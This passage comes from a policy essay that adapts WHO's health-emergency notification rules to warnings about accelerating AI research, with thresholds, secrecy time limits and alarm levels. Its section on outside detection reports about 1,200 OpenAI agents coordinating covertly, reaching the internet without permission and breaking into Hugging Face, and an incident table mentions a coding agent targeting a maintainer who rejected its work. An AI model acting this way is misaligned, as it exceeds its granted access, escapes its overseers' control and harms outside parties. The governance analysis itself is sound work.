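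Most of the evidence behind the figure is still secret. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. It let METR state its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose the removals, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but can't check the conclusion themselves. The full evidence would not have settled the matter either, because much of it was open to several interpretations.

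Anthropic had more control here than a government that reports an outbreak. Under Article 11, the government cannot veto sharing once a condition for it applies.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic judges whether its own models have crossed that threshold, much as a country decides under the IHR whether its own health event must be reported. METR had seen enough of the evidence to publish a second opinion from outside the company.

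Anthropic says it plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. The evaluators would report incidents and monitor metrics like those Anthropic published in September. This would be an improvement, but it would still be voluntary.

### Publish the evidence, or report it in confidence?

IFP thinks companies should publish most of this information. It argues that the leading companies in the United States and China probably know the general technical measures already, so publishing them would hardly change who is ahead. Figures on how far a particular company has automated its research are more sensitive, but IFP thinks the public interest in them outweighs the commercial cost. Only especially sensitive material, such as a breakthrough that foreign companies lack, might go to the US government alone. IFP adds that openness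 used to be normal, citing the detailed information OpenAI published in 2020 on the design and training of GPT-3.

OpenAI's release of its loss data supports this view. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position but thought shared safety measures were more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Anthropic's removal of evidence from the METR assessment counts against this view, but a company has commercial reasons to remove too much, and outsiders can't tell how much of the missing evidence its rivals already knew.

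The main weakness of IFP's proposal is that it doesn't recommend a legal duty to publish these figures. Companies could stop whenever the numbers became embarrassing or valuable. In 2024, for example, many leading companies stopped disclosing how much computing power they used for pretraining, as Chan and colleagues note.

IFP does support mandatory incident reporting, and describes two bills that Congress was considering in August 2026. The FRONTIER Act would require companies to send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover models that a company uses only internally, including any that shows, unprompted, that it can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. That clause would come close to requiring companies to notify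 the government of acceleration.

Chan, Winter and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring companies to send standardised reports to governments and outside auditors. Pachocki and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, co-wrote their paper, so the idea has some support among leaders of the companies that would have to report.

Their concern is an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research so much that years of progress take months or less. Whether one could happen depends partly on the returns to research effort, called r. Once AI does all the research, each improvement in AI adds to the research workforce, but further improvements also become harder to find. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because the growth in the workforce outweighs the added difficulty, and fades if r is below 1. Central estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9,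 though they rest on limited data.

If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, its pace would increase tenfold within about a year and a half. At a steady growth rate, the pace would double every five or six months, so a government that received annual reports could miss two doublings between reports.

The reports that Chan, Winter and colleagues propose would cover possible limits on progress, such as a shortage of computing power, and how companies supervise their AI systems. They would also include signs that an explosion had begun, such as the share of research contributions that AI systems produce. Countries could agree on norms for reporting early-warning signs, similar to notification under the IHR. For close supervision, Chan, Winter and colleagues draw on examples from outside health, namely the American agencies that oversee nuclear plants and banks.

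A government that hears of Ebola in a neighboring country wants the disease to stop, but one that hears of faster AI research may want to copy it. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that a state might threaten or attack a rival it feared was about to gain a decisive military lead. Publishing evidence of acceleration could provoke that fear, but so could a leak from a confidential report. A government that alone held the evidence could also use it to get further ahead in AI.

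On balance, companies should have to publish how fast their research is moving and how uncertain the estimate is, while the methods behind the speed-up stay confidential. The METR assessment shows that it is possible to separate the estimate from the methods, at least roughly. A legal duty to publish would stop a company from withdrawing the estimate just when it became alarming.

### An always-notify list for AI incidents

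In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) borrow directly from the IHR. They designed eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and tried them on ten incidents. Each incident goes through the criteria in order and gets one of three results: "escalate" if countries need to coordinate, "alert" if they should share information or offer help, and "discard" if no international response is needed.

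| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
| 1. Cause | Did AI help to cause the incident? |
| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude it, for example because it is military? |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did AI assist with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did a model's weights escape, or did the developer lose control? |
| 4. Pattern | Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents? |
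| 5. Harm | What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-point scale? |
| 6. Spread | Does containing it require countries to coordinate? |
| 7. Irreversibility | Has permanent damage in one country affected others? |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that exists elsewhere? |

The third criterion is whether an incident is on the always-notify list. Any incident on the list escalates at once, even if nobody has yet been harmed, just as a single case of smallpox does under the International Health Regulations.

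Gomez and colleagues have a good reason for not waiting for proof of harm. A developer may see its model help someone with a weapon, but it can't see what that person does next. Yet most current rules require such proof. For example, California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, counts the escape of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage.

For each test incident, the researchers asked whether the criteria would have triggered a response, at which step, and on what evidence. They also varied the details to see when the result would change.

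| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | State-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage; users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without consent; chatbot users suffered psychological harm; Russian military intelligence ran influence campaigns with AI-generated news; a Russian-linked network planted disinformation in AI training data |
| Alert | A platform for AI agents exposed its database; an AI coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
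| Discard | An alleged plot to use ricin, with no confirmed role for AI; military use of AI to select targets; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a violent user |

The criteria worked best on sudden, severe incidents with a clear link to AI, such as the hacking campaign. They worked less well on harms made up of many small incidents. Grok produced about 6,700 of the images an hour at its peak, and about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A single image or conversation would not have counted as severe, so these cases escalated only because the fourth criterion let the researchers assess the images or conversations together.

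Even then, neither case reached level 4 in any category of harm when the researchers applied the scale's numerical definitions. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that the scale cannot combine moderate harms of different kinds. Two of the five escalations therefore seem to have depended more on the researchers' judgement than on the written rule.

The case about the violent user matters most for a confidential holder of evidence. OpenAI's systems had flagged conversations with a person who later carried out a school shooting, and the company allegedly did not alert the authorities. The criteria exclude the case because AI did not cause the shooting. They do not cover failure to pass on a warning, which is what most of WHO's critics complained about in 2014 and 2020.

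The test used ten incidents, chosen and judged by the people who wrote the criteria, so it can show where the design fails but not how often it would give the right answer. Gomez and colleagues recognise that other assessors might judge the same cases differently, and recommend exercises with a wider range of participants.

### Would gradual acceleration trigger the criteria?

The ten incidents don't include a speed-up in AI research. Suppose one company's research becomes 5% faster every month. After a year it is about 80% faster, and there has been no accident, theft or victim. The case meets the first criterion because AI caused the change, and no exclusion applies. But nothing on the always-notify list has happened, and there are no earlier incidents, injuries or near misses to assess, so the result is "discard".

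Gomez and colleagues found a similar problem with what they call standing conditions, continuing harms with no clear beginning or end, such as the psychological effects of chatbots. Under a rule built for separate events, these harms may go undetected or be treated as a permanent emergency. They propose borrowing a method from finance, where a bank expects some fraud and raises the alarm only when its losses exceed a set tolerance, so the trigger is an abnormal change in the rate.

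This method suits acceleration well, but it depends heavily on the baseline. With a tolerance of 50%, the monitor would raise the alarm in the ninth month if it compared the company in the example with its pace at the start of the year. If it instead compared each quarter with the previous one, it would find an increase of about 16% every time and never raise the alarm.

Even a fixed baseline can leave doubt about whether a limit has been breached. METR used one, and its range of 1.3 to 3 times includes values above and below a 50% tolerance. Anyone holding such evidence in confidence would have to decide whether a probable breach was enough to act on. That kind of uncertainty divided the COVID-19 committee in January 2020.

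Adding acceleration to the always-notify list would avoid the baseline problem but would be hard to justify. Gomez and colleagues set three conditions for escalating before any harm occurs: there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its results. Acceleration could plausibly meet the first and third. The second is much harder to establish, because nobody knows how likely disaster is when research is twice as fast as before.

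The AI Incident Reporting Act is more practical because it turns a gradual change into an event. A company would have to report when a model first showed a particular ability, regardless of any change in the overall pace. This would still require agreement on what counts as materially accelerating research. Gomez and colleagues argue that no trigger can work until there are shared definitions and continuous data. At present, Anthropic's figures on supervised work can't be compared with OpenAI's loss on its own code.

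### The cryptography warning of December 2026

While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI each found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In December 2026 the two companies had to decide whom to warn. Their findings concerned the security of encryption, not the speed of AI research, so they were not evidence of AI acceleration, but the case is a useful example of how companies pass on a confidential warning.

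The companies told the US government first. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. The United States also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms in current use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

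On 5 December, the companies published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027. They did not name the algorithms or reveal their methods.

This gave people something useful to do without helping attackers, but it also left them to guess what had been found. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, and the Financial Times reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. Anthropic had been more open on 30 November about a separate result, when it published an attack on a kind of mathematical problem that some post-quantum encryption relies on. A panel of cryptographers found that the attack did not break the American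 standards.

The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The joint statement announced no pause. Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay in one country or a few companies.

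The warning moved quickly, but no international rule determined who received it. Britain learned of the discovery through its relationship with Washington, and a government without such ties had no right to an early briefing. The companies had an easier task than someone with evidence of AI acceleration would, because safer encryption already existed and they could tell people to adopt it sooner.

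### No international body to tell

No international body appears to receive evidence of AI acceleration regularly, and none has the power to demand it. The network of government AI institutes, which began in 2024 with ten members including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, works mainly on methods for testing models. Its members may share what they learn, but no rule requires them to. In August 2026 IFP was still recommending that countries with such institutes work together on guidelines for automated AI research and ways to verify that others follow them.

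The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 experts assess existing research and summarise it in an annual report. They could describe an acceleration after others had published the evidence, but they can't require a company to hand over private data. A yearly report would also be slow for a warning.

The European Union comes closest, because its AI Act requires companies that offer their models in Europe to report serious incidents and, for some models, to disclose how much computing power they used in training. But Gomez and colleagues point out that nearly all the act's categories of serious incident apply only after harm has occurred. Chan, Winter and colleagues find that existing reporting rules in Europe and in American states either don't adequately cover companies' use of AI in their own research or don't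 specify what to measure.

The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI companies, also have no agreed channel for warning each other about AI acceleration. IFP proposes that the United States use its existing talks with China to develop joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities. Until the two countries agree on guidelines like these, neither government has a duty to tell the other that AI research on its territory has begun to accelerate.

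## Which of WHO's rules would suit a body holding AI evidence?

Governments that wanted an international body to receive evidence of AI acceleration would have to write its rules. They could start from the International Health Regulations, but several assumptions behind those regulations hold for outbreaks but not for AI research. Most published proposals concern national rules for AI companies, so suggestions here about an international body are inferences unless attributed to a named source.

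### Who would report?

A health ministry can learn of an outbreak from the hospitals it runs or regulates, but a government may have no comparable source of information about an AI company. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, point out that companies may permanently keep some of their most advanced systems for internal use. Outsiders could not then judge with any confidence what such a system does or how dangerous it is.

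A duty that fell only on states would therefore fail, because a government can't report what its companies haven't told it. An AI version of Article 6 would need a supporting national law. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes one under which a company that discovers an incident quickly notifies a government agency, which coordinates the response if necessary. The company and the agency would each name people to contact, and companies could use a 24-hour emergency phone line, like the one for reporting nuclear incidents in the United States.

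The time limit should start when the company has the figures. Otherwise the company and its government could each delay in the way Article 6 already allows. If the company had 72 hours to report to its government, and the government had 48 hours to pass the report on, the body would hear within five days, whatever either of them thought of the figures.

Deciding which government should report is harder, because one AI project can be in several countries at once. IFP cites a White House claim that the Chinese company Moonshot used cloud services to train its Kimi K3 model on American-designed chips in Thailand. China, Thailand and the United States could each argue that another country should report. The state where the company has its headquarters should have the main duty. The state that hosts the computers should report what it sees, much as Article 9 requires countries to report imported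 cases.

### Finding out without being told

A hidden outbreak often comes to light when a sick traveller arrives in another country. AI research occasionally produces similar evidence outside the company doing it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe one case in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Roughly 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI, which were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity tests, coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, an AI infrastructure company.

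As a victim of the break-in, Hugging Face could raise the alarm. But when a company's research merely becomes twice as fast, nobody outside the company has anything to report. IFP notes that neither California's nor New York's law on advanced AI would have required OpenAI to disclose even the break-in.

Outsiders can look for physical signs. IFP wants American intelligence agencies to track large collections of chips abroad with methods such as satellite images and infrared sensors. It also describes devices that would record a data centre's power use to infer what kind of work its computers were doing. Such methods might show that a company was training a large model, but probably not that its researchers were making discoveries faster. They are also immature, and even on optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on ways to verify how others use AI computing power.

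*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the American research organisation RAND, describes such indirect signals as far less reliable than companies' own monitoring. An AI body would therefore need people inside the companies. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that governments could require companies to accept independent on-site auditors.

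Employees could also report what auditors miss. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI research, so some insiders are concerned. California protects some whistleblowers, but only if they reasonably believe that their employer is creating a catastrophic danger or breaking the law. Someone who knows only that research has become twice as fast might not qualify. The body's founding agreement should protect anyone who sends it the agreed figures, even if they can't show a danger, which is a protection the Health Regulations don't give doctors.

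### What would count as proof?

A laboratory can usually confirm whether a patient has Ebola if it uses the right test, but no single test can show whether AI research has accelerated. Sarma and colleagues cite a randomised trial by METR in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools dated from early 2025 and current ones are far better, but the trial is still a good reason not to base a warning on staff's own estimates of their productivity.

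Accurate figures can mislead too. Sarma and colleagues point out that a company may have to automate more of its research just to keep up its present pace. A rise in automation would then be a sign that progress was getting harder.

To limit such disputes, governments should agree on the measures, the base period and the method of calculation before any company reports. They should also require two measures that are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason, such as the computing power needed to reach a fixed test score and a randomised trial of research tasks. If the two gave conflicting results, the body could still issue a warning, but it would have to publish both results.

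### Could a warning make things worse?

AI companies and governments may react to a warning by speeding up, whereas a virus doesn't spread faster because WHO has announced it. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, which began as an observation about progress in computer chips. Chip companies adopted it as a target, and Gordon Moore called it more or less self-fulfilling. If an international body announced that one AI company had doubled its pace, rivals might treat that pace as the new standard.

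IFP counters that rivals probably know the general technical measures already. That is convincing for figures about the whole industry, but less so for news about one company. Rivals who know that automation helps may still not know that anybody has doubled the pace of research with it, and learning that this is possible would give them a stronger reason to spend money on trying. Leaving out the company's name would give little protection when the news could be about only a handful of companies.

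Still, the companies are already racing, and several have made automated research an explicit goal, so a warning would add to existing pressure. The body could limit the effect by describing the pace of progress but not the methods behind it. It could also collect figures from every company on the same day each month, so that rivals would learn nothing from the fact that a company had sent a report.

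### What could governments do after a warning?

Article 18 of WHO's Regulations already lists measures that WHO can recommend, such as reviewing where travellers have been, requiring vaccination, isolating patients and screening people as they leave an affected area. Under Article 17, the Director-General is meant to avoid measures that are more restrictive or intrusive than reasonable alternatives. Officials know what the measures are and roughly how they work, though they may argue about which ones a disease calls for.

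No such list exists for AI acceleration. IFP reports that the US government and the leading companies have not agreed on any guidelines for an explosion in capabilities. It suggests that companies could move researchers and computing power from the riskiest automated research to safety work or new uses of existing AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues want governments to consider limits on how much capabilities may grow in a given period, and ways to pause particular research jobs in data centres. They also warn that a government could abuse such powers to slow every company except a favoured one.

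In February 2020, many governments knew of an emergency but did not know how to respond. A warning about AI without advice would leave governments in the same position. Before the body issues its first warning, its members should agree on a short list of non-binding measures, starting with those that would be useful even after a false alarm. For example, a government could check whether its own companies show the same trend, fix known weaknesses in important software, and test whether people can still follow what AI researchers are doing.

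### Three companies and one notification

An invented case shows how much rewriting the health rules would need. Alder and Birch are American AI companies, and Cedar is Chinese. Each company sends its government figures for the same two measures in March and September, with March as the base period.

| Company | Research that AI completes with only high-level supervision | Time for the computing needed to reach a fixed score to halve |
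|---|---|---|
| Alder | 20%, then 55% | 6 months, then 3 |
| Birch | 25%, then 40% | 6 months, then 4.5 |
| Cedar | 15%, then 30% | 6 months, then 6 |

Alder's algorithms are improving twice as fast as in March, and Birch's are improving a third faster. Cedar has doubled its automation, but its algorithms are improving no faster. This illustrates the warning by Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, that no single metric tracks automation and its effects perfectly.

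Under Annex 2, a state must notify WHO if it answers "yes" to any two of four questions. The table gives a possible AI version of each.

| Question in Annex 2 | Proposed wording | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the impact on public health serious? | Could systems now in development cause severe harm for which nobody has tested a safeguard? | Arguable | Arguable | No |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Is progress at least 50% faster than in the base period? | Yes | No | No |
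| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | Could the effects reach other countries before they could prepare? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Does AI complete over half of the research with only high-level supervision? | Yes | No | No |

WHO's question about whether an event is unusual would suit a body holding AI evidence best, but it needs a numerical threshold. Gomez and colleagues point to the European Union's rules for computer failures at financial firms, which use thresholds such as more than 10% of users affected or a failure lasting more than 24 hours. A threshold of 50% is arbitrary, but a company and its government can't easily dispute that 100% exceeds it.

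The question about serious impact is harder to adapt, because faster research may have no victims yet. The new wording is about future harm, so the answer depends on judgement. An official who wanted to avoid reporting could always say that existing safeguards were adequate.

Governments should drop the question about international spread. Almost every leading AI company has customers or imitators abroad, so the answer would nearly always be "yes" and wouldn't distinguish Alder from Cedar. They should also drop the question about trade restrictions, since the prospect of new export controls would give a government another reason to keep quiet. The proposed replacement is about human supervision. Its threshold comes from Sarma and colleagues, who suggest that planners revise their assumptions once AI has substantially automated more than 50% of AI research.

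With three questions left and two "yes" answers required, the United States would have to notify the body about Alder but not about Birch. It could still consult the body informally about Birch, as Article 8 allows for doubtful outbreaks. If the test had kept the question about spread, one arguable answer about safeguards would have been enough to require a report on Birch too.

### When could the body tell other states?

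The body now has Alder's figures and has promised to keep them confidential. Article 11 lists the conditions under which WHO may share an official report with all states, and each condition needs new wording.

| Condition in Article 11 | Proposed wording | Met in September? |
|---|---|---|
| The Director-General has declared a PHEIC | The head of the body has declared an AI emergency | No |
| WHO has confirmed international spread | Companies in two countries have passed the pace threshold, or someone abroad has stolen the system | No, only Alder has passed it |
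| Control measures will probably fail because of the nature of the disease or its source | The system has evaded its safeguards in a realistic test | Not known |
| The state cannot carry out the necessary measures | Neither the company nor its government can check the research that AI does | Arguable |
| International traffic requires immediate control measures | The company will release the system before other governments can prepare | Only if Alder plans an early release |

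The condition about state capacity needs the fewest changes to apply to AI. Other countries have reason to worry about a company whose researchers no longer understand their own systems, just as they do about a hospital without staff.

The condition about traffic leaves a serious gap for systems that companies don't release. If Alder planned to sell its new system in November, the body could warn other governments in September. But if Alder kept the system for its own research, as Stix and colleagues expect companies to do more often, the case might meet none of the conditions, and the body would then have to keep its evidence secret longest for the system outsiders knew least about.

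### How long is too long?

A time limit on secrecy would close that gap, and the delay formula from the health record, 2^(d/T), helps to set one. For Alder, d is the delay and T is the time its software takes to double in efficiency, now three months.

T could shrink once AI does all the research. Chan, Winter and colleagues model this case, with the growth rate of software quality, A, proportional to A^(λ−β), where λ measures how much additional research labour contributes and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Averaged estimates from three areas of AI research give λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long.

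If Alder automated all its research and followed this pattern, starting from a doubling time of three months, its eighth doubling would begin after about 11 months and take about 13 days. The table compares Alder's current pace with a doubling time of two weeks, using three delays from WHO's history.

| Delay | Where it occurred | Growth if T is 3 months | Growth if T is 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
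| 2 days | Wait for the Ebola committee that WHO avoided in 2026 | 1.02 times | 1.10 times |
| 8 days | COVID-19, 22 to 30 January 2020 | 1.06 times | 1.49 times |
| 30 days | COVID-19, first report to declaration | 1.26 times | 4.4 times |

A month of consultation would be unfortunate but tolerable at Alder's present pace. At the faster pace, Alder's reported figures would be far out of date by the time the body warned governments.

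Progress may never reach the faster pace. The model leaves out shortages of computing power and data, and Chan, Winter and colleagues note that large training runs can take three months or more, which might prevent such short doubling times. The comparison with disease is also imprecise. Doubling the number of Ebola cases roughly doubles the number of people in danger, but doubling software efficiency might change nothing, or might let a system do something dangerous for the first time.

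A limit set in days would soon be wrong because nobody knows how T will change. A better rule would let the body tell other states once it had held a report for a quarter of the company's latest doubling time, unless the pace had fallen back below the threshold. Alder's report would stay secret for about three weeks now, or three and a half days if the company's doubling time fell to two weeks. In both cases, growth during the wait would be about 19% (a factor of 2^(1/4)).

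### How likely must the danger be?

Being allowed to warn does not settle whether a warning is wise. Let p be the probability that Alder's acceleration is a real danger, C the cost of a false alarm and L the loss from silence if the danger is real. Silence costs pL on average. A warning that prevents the whole loss costs (1 − p)C on average, because it does harm only when there was no danger. Warning is therefore better when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, or:

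p > C/(C + L)

Suppose a false alarm would cost $10 billion in lost investment and needless restrictions, and failing to warn of a real danger would cost $90 billion. The body should then warn once the probability of danger exceeds 10%. If failing to warn would cost $990 billion, the threshold falls to 1%.

Now suppose that all the experts put the probability at 5%. A government that believes the lower estimate of L will oppose a warning and one that believes the higher estimate will demand one, although they agree on every fact about Alder. More data from the company could change p, but it would do little to settle L. Officials estimating L for influenza can start from the damage earlier pandemics did. Nobody has seen the disaster that an AI warning is meant to prevent, and people differ over how to value outcomes such as losing control of AI systems.

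Sarma and colleagues argue that anyone can justify almost any precaution by pointing to a catastrophe. In the formula, a large enough L pushes the threshold towards zero, and the body would then have to issue a warning about every report it received. They add that the harm from excessive caution is easy to underestimate, because nobody can count the research that regulation discouraged.

The formula also assumes that governments know what to do. If a warning would prevent only a fifth of the loss, L/5 replaces L, and the threshold in the $90 billion case rises from 10% to about 36%. Preparing a response in advance would therefore make it reasonable to warn earlier.

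The formula can separate the scientific question from the political one. Governments should argue about L when they set up the body, and agree on a probability that justifies each kind of warning. The head of the body would then have to estimate only p when a real case arrived. The compromise over L would still be political, but governments would reach it before they knew whose company was involved.

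### Five rules for the new body

Five features of the health system, or of proposals to reform it, deserve serious consideration for AI: conditions for release written in advance, sharing information with states before any public alarm, more than one level of alarm, a decision-maker who can act without waiting for a committee, and disclosure when a notifier refuses to cooperate.

Governments should adopt **conditions, written in advance, for releasing confidential evidence**. A company is more likely to report candidly if it knows when secrecy will end, and a powerful government will have less room to bargain over each case.

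Sarma and colleagues make the best case against fixed thresholds, which they call trip wires. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and tests that experts expected to remain hard for years, but no single result changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to choose in advance, and people disagree about their significance once they are crossed. A company could also arrange its work to stay just under a limit.

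This objection is strong against automatic responses, such as a compulsory pause in research, but weaker against automatic sharing, which gives governments information and lets them decide how to respond. The thresholds will still become outdated, so the members should revise them every year.

**Sharing with states before any public alarm.** An advance briefing would give officials time to check the facts and prepare advice. But the governments that receive it are also competitors, and one might try to steal Alder's system. IFP says AI companies can't currently stop well-resourced state hackers from stealing their systems. Officials might also trade shares on the news.

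The head start should therefore be short, perhaps 48 hours before any public alarm, and the briefing should cover the pace of research but not the methods. National laws should require companies to publish that pace anyway, which would leave less to leak.

The AI body should have **more than one level of alarm**, including the lower levels that governments refused to give WHO. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the EU's code of practice for AI models already recommends similar tiers of risk, based on what models can measurably do, including at least one tier that no current model has reached.

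The warning formula is also a reason to have several levels, because a false alarm costs less when the warning is quiet. The table keeps L at $90 billion and assumes a false alarm would cost $1 billion, $10 billion or $60 billion, depending on the level.

| Level | Who hears | What governments should do | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Governments, in confidence | Check whether their own companies show the same trend | About 1% |
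| Alert | Everyone | Strengthen software and test safeguards | 10% |
| Emergency | Everyone | Consider slowing or pausing specified kinds of research | 40% |

With the probability at 5%, the two governments that disagreed about a public warning over Alder could both support a notice.

As with WHO, a nervous official might keep issuing lower alarms to avoid a higher one, even as the evidence got worse. Giving each level its own threshold and action would make this harder to hide. The head of the body should also have to publish the estimated probability with every public alarm, and explain afterwards why earlier notices had not led to a higher alarm.

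**A decision-maker who does not have to wait for a committee.** If AI progress doubled every two weeks, waiting eight days for divided experts would be a serious delay. Yet giving one official this power is riskier for AI than for disease. When Tedros declared the Ebola emergency in May 2026 before his committee had met, he had laboratory results and had consulted both affected countries. The head of an AI body might have only one company's disputed figures, and declaring an emergency by mistake could cause a market panic or lead one state to threaten another.

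The head should be able to issue notices, issue alerts and declare emergencies alone. An emergency declaration should lapse after seven days unless the expert committee confirms it. A slow or divided committee could then end a declaration but could not delay it.

**Disclosure when a notifier refuses to cooperate.** Under the 2024 amendments, which the European Commission reproduces, WHO should share what it knows when a state turns down its help and the risk is large enough. An AI body needs a similar rule because a company could otherwise answer the first questions and ignore the difficult ones. The rule would be weaker than in health because WHO often has reports from doctors or neighbouring countries, while an AI body might know almost nothing about Alder except what Alder had told it.

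The body should therefore publish the refusal and the questions that remain unanswered, as WHO did with Tanzania in 2019, while keeping the company's technical secrets confidential. It should also make cooperation less risky for companies. Under the EU's code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and an AI body could treat reports of acceleration figures the same way.

The most serious objection is that a powerful state may leave, as the United States has left WHO. This applies to all five rules, but most of all to this one, because public criticism gives a government a reason to leave. The United States and China would also distrust the body for opposite reasons. IFP wants the United States to extend its lead with tighter controls on chips. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), led by researchers from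 the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge, calls for a system centred on the United Nations and objects that export controls are leaving less room for cooperation.

Reciprocity would give both countries a reason to stay, because a state that stopped reporting would no longer receive notices about other countries' companies. If the United States stopped, it would lose an official source on Chinese AI research, which IFP considers important enough to justify more spying. But a government that believed its companies were far ahead might leave just when its evidence mattered most, since it would have a lot to hide and would expect to learn little from the others.

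If the United States withdrew, the remaining members could still require reports from any company that sold AI in their markets, as the European Union already does for serious incidents. Alder would then have to report unless it gave up those customers or used its best system only internally.
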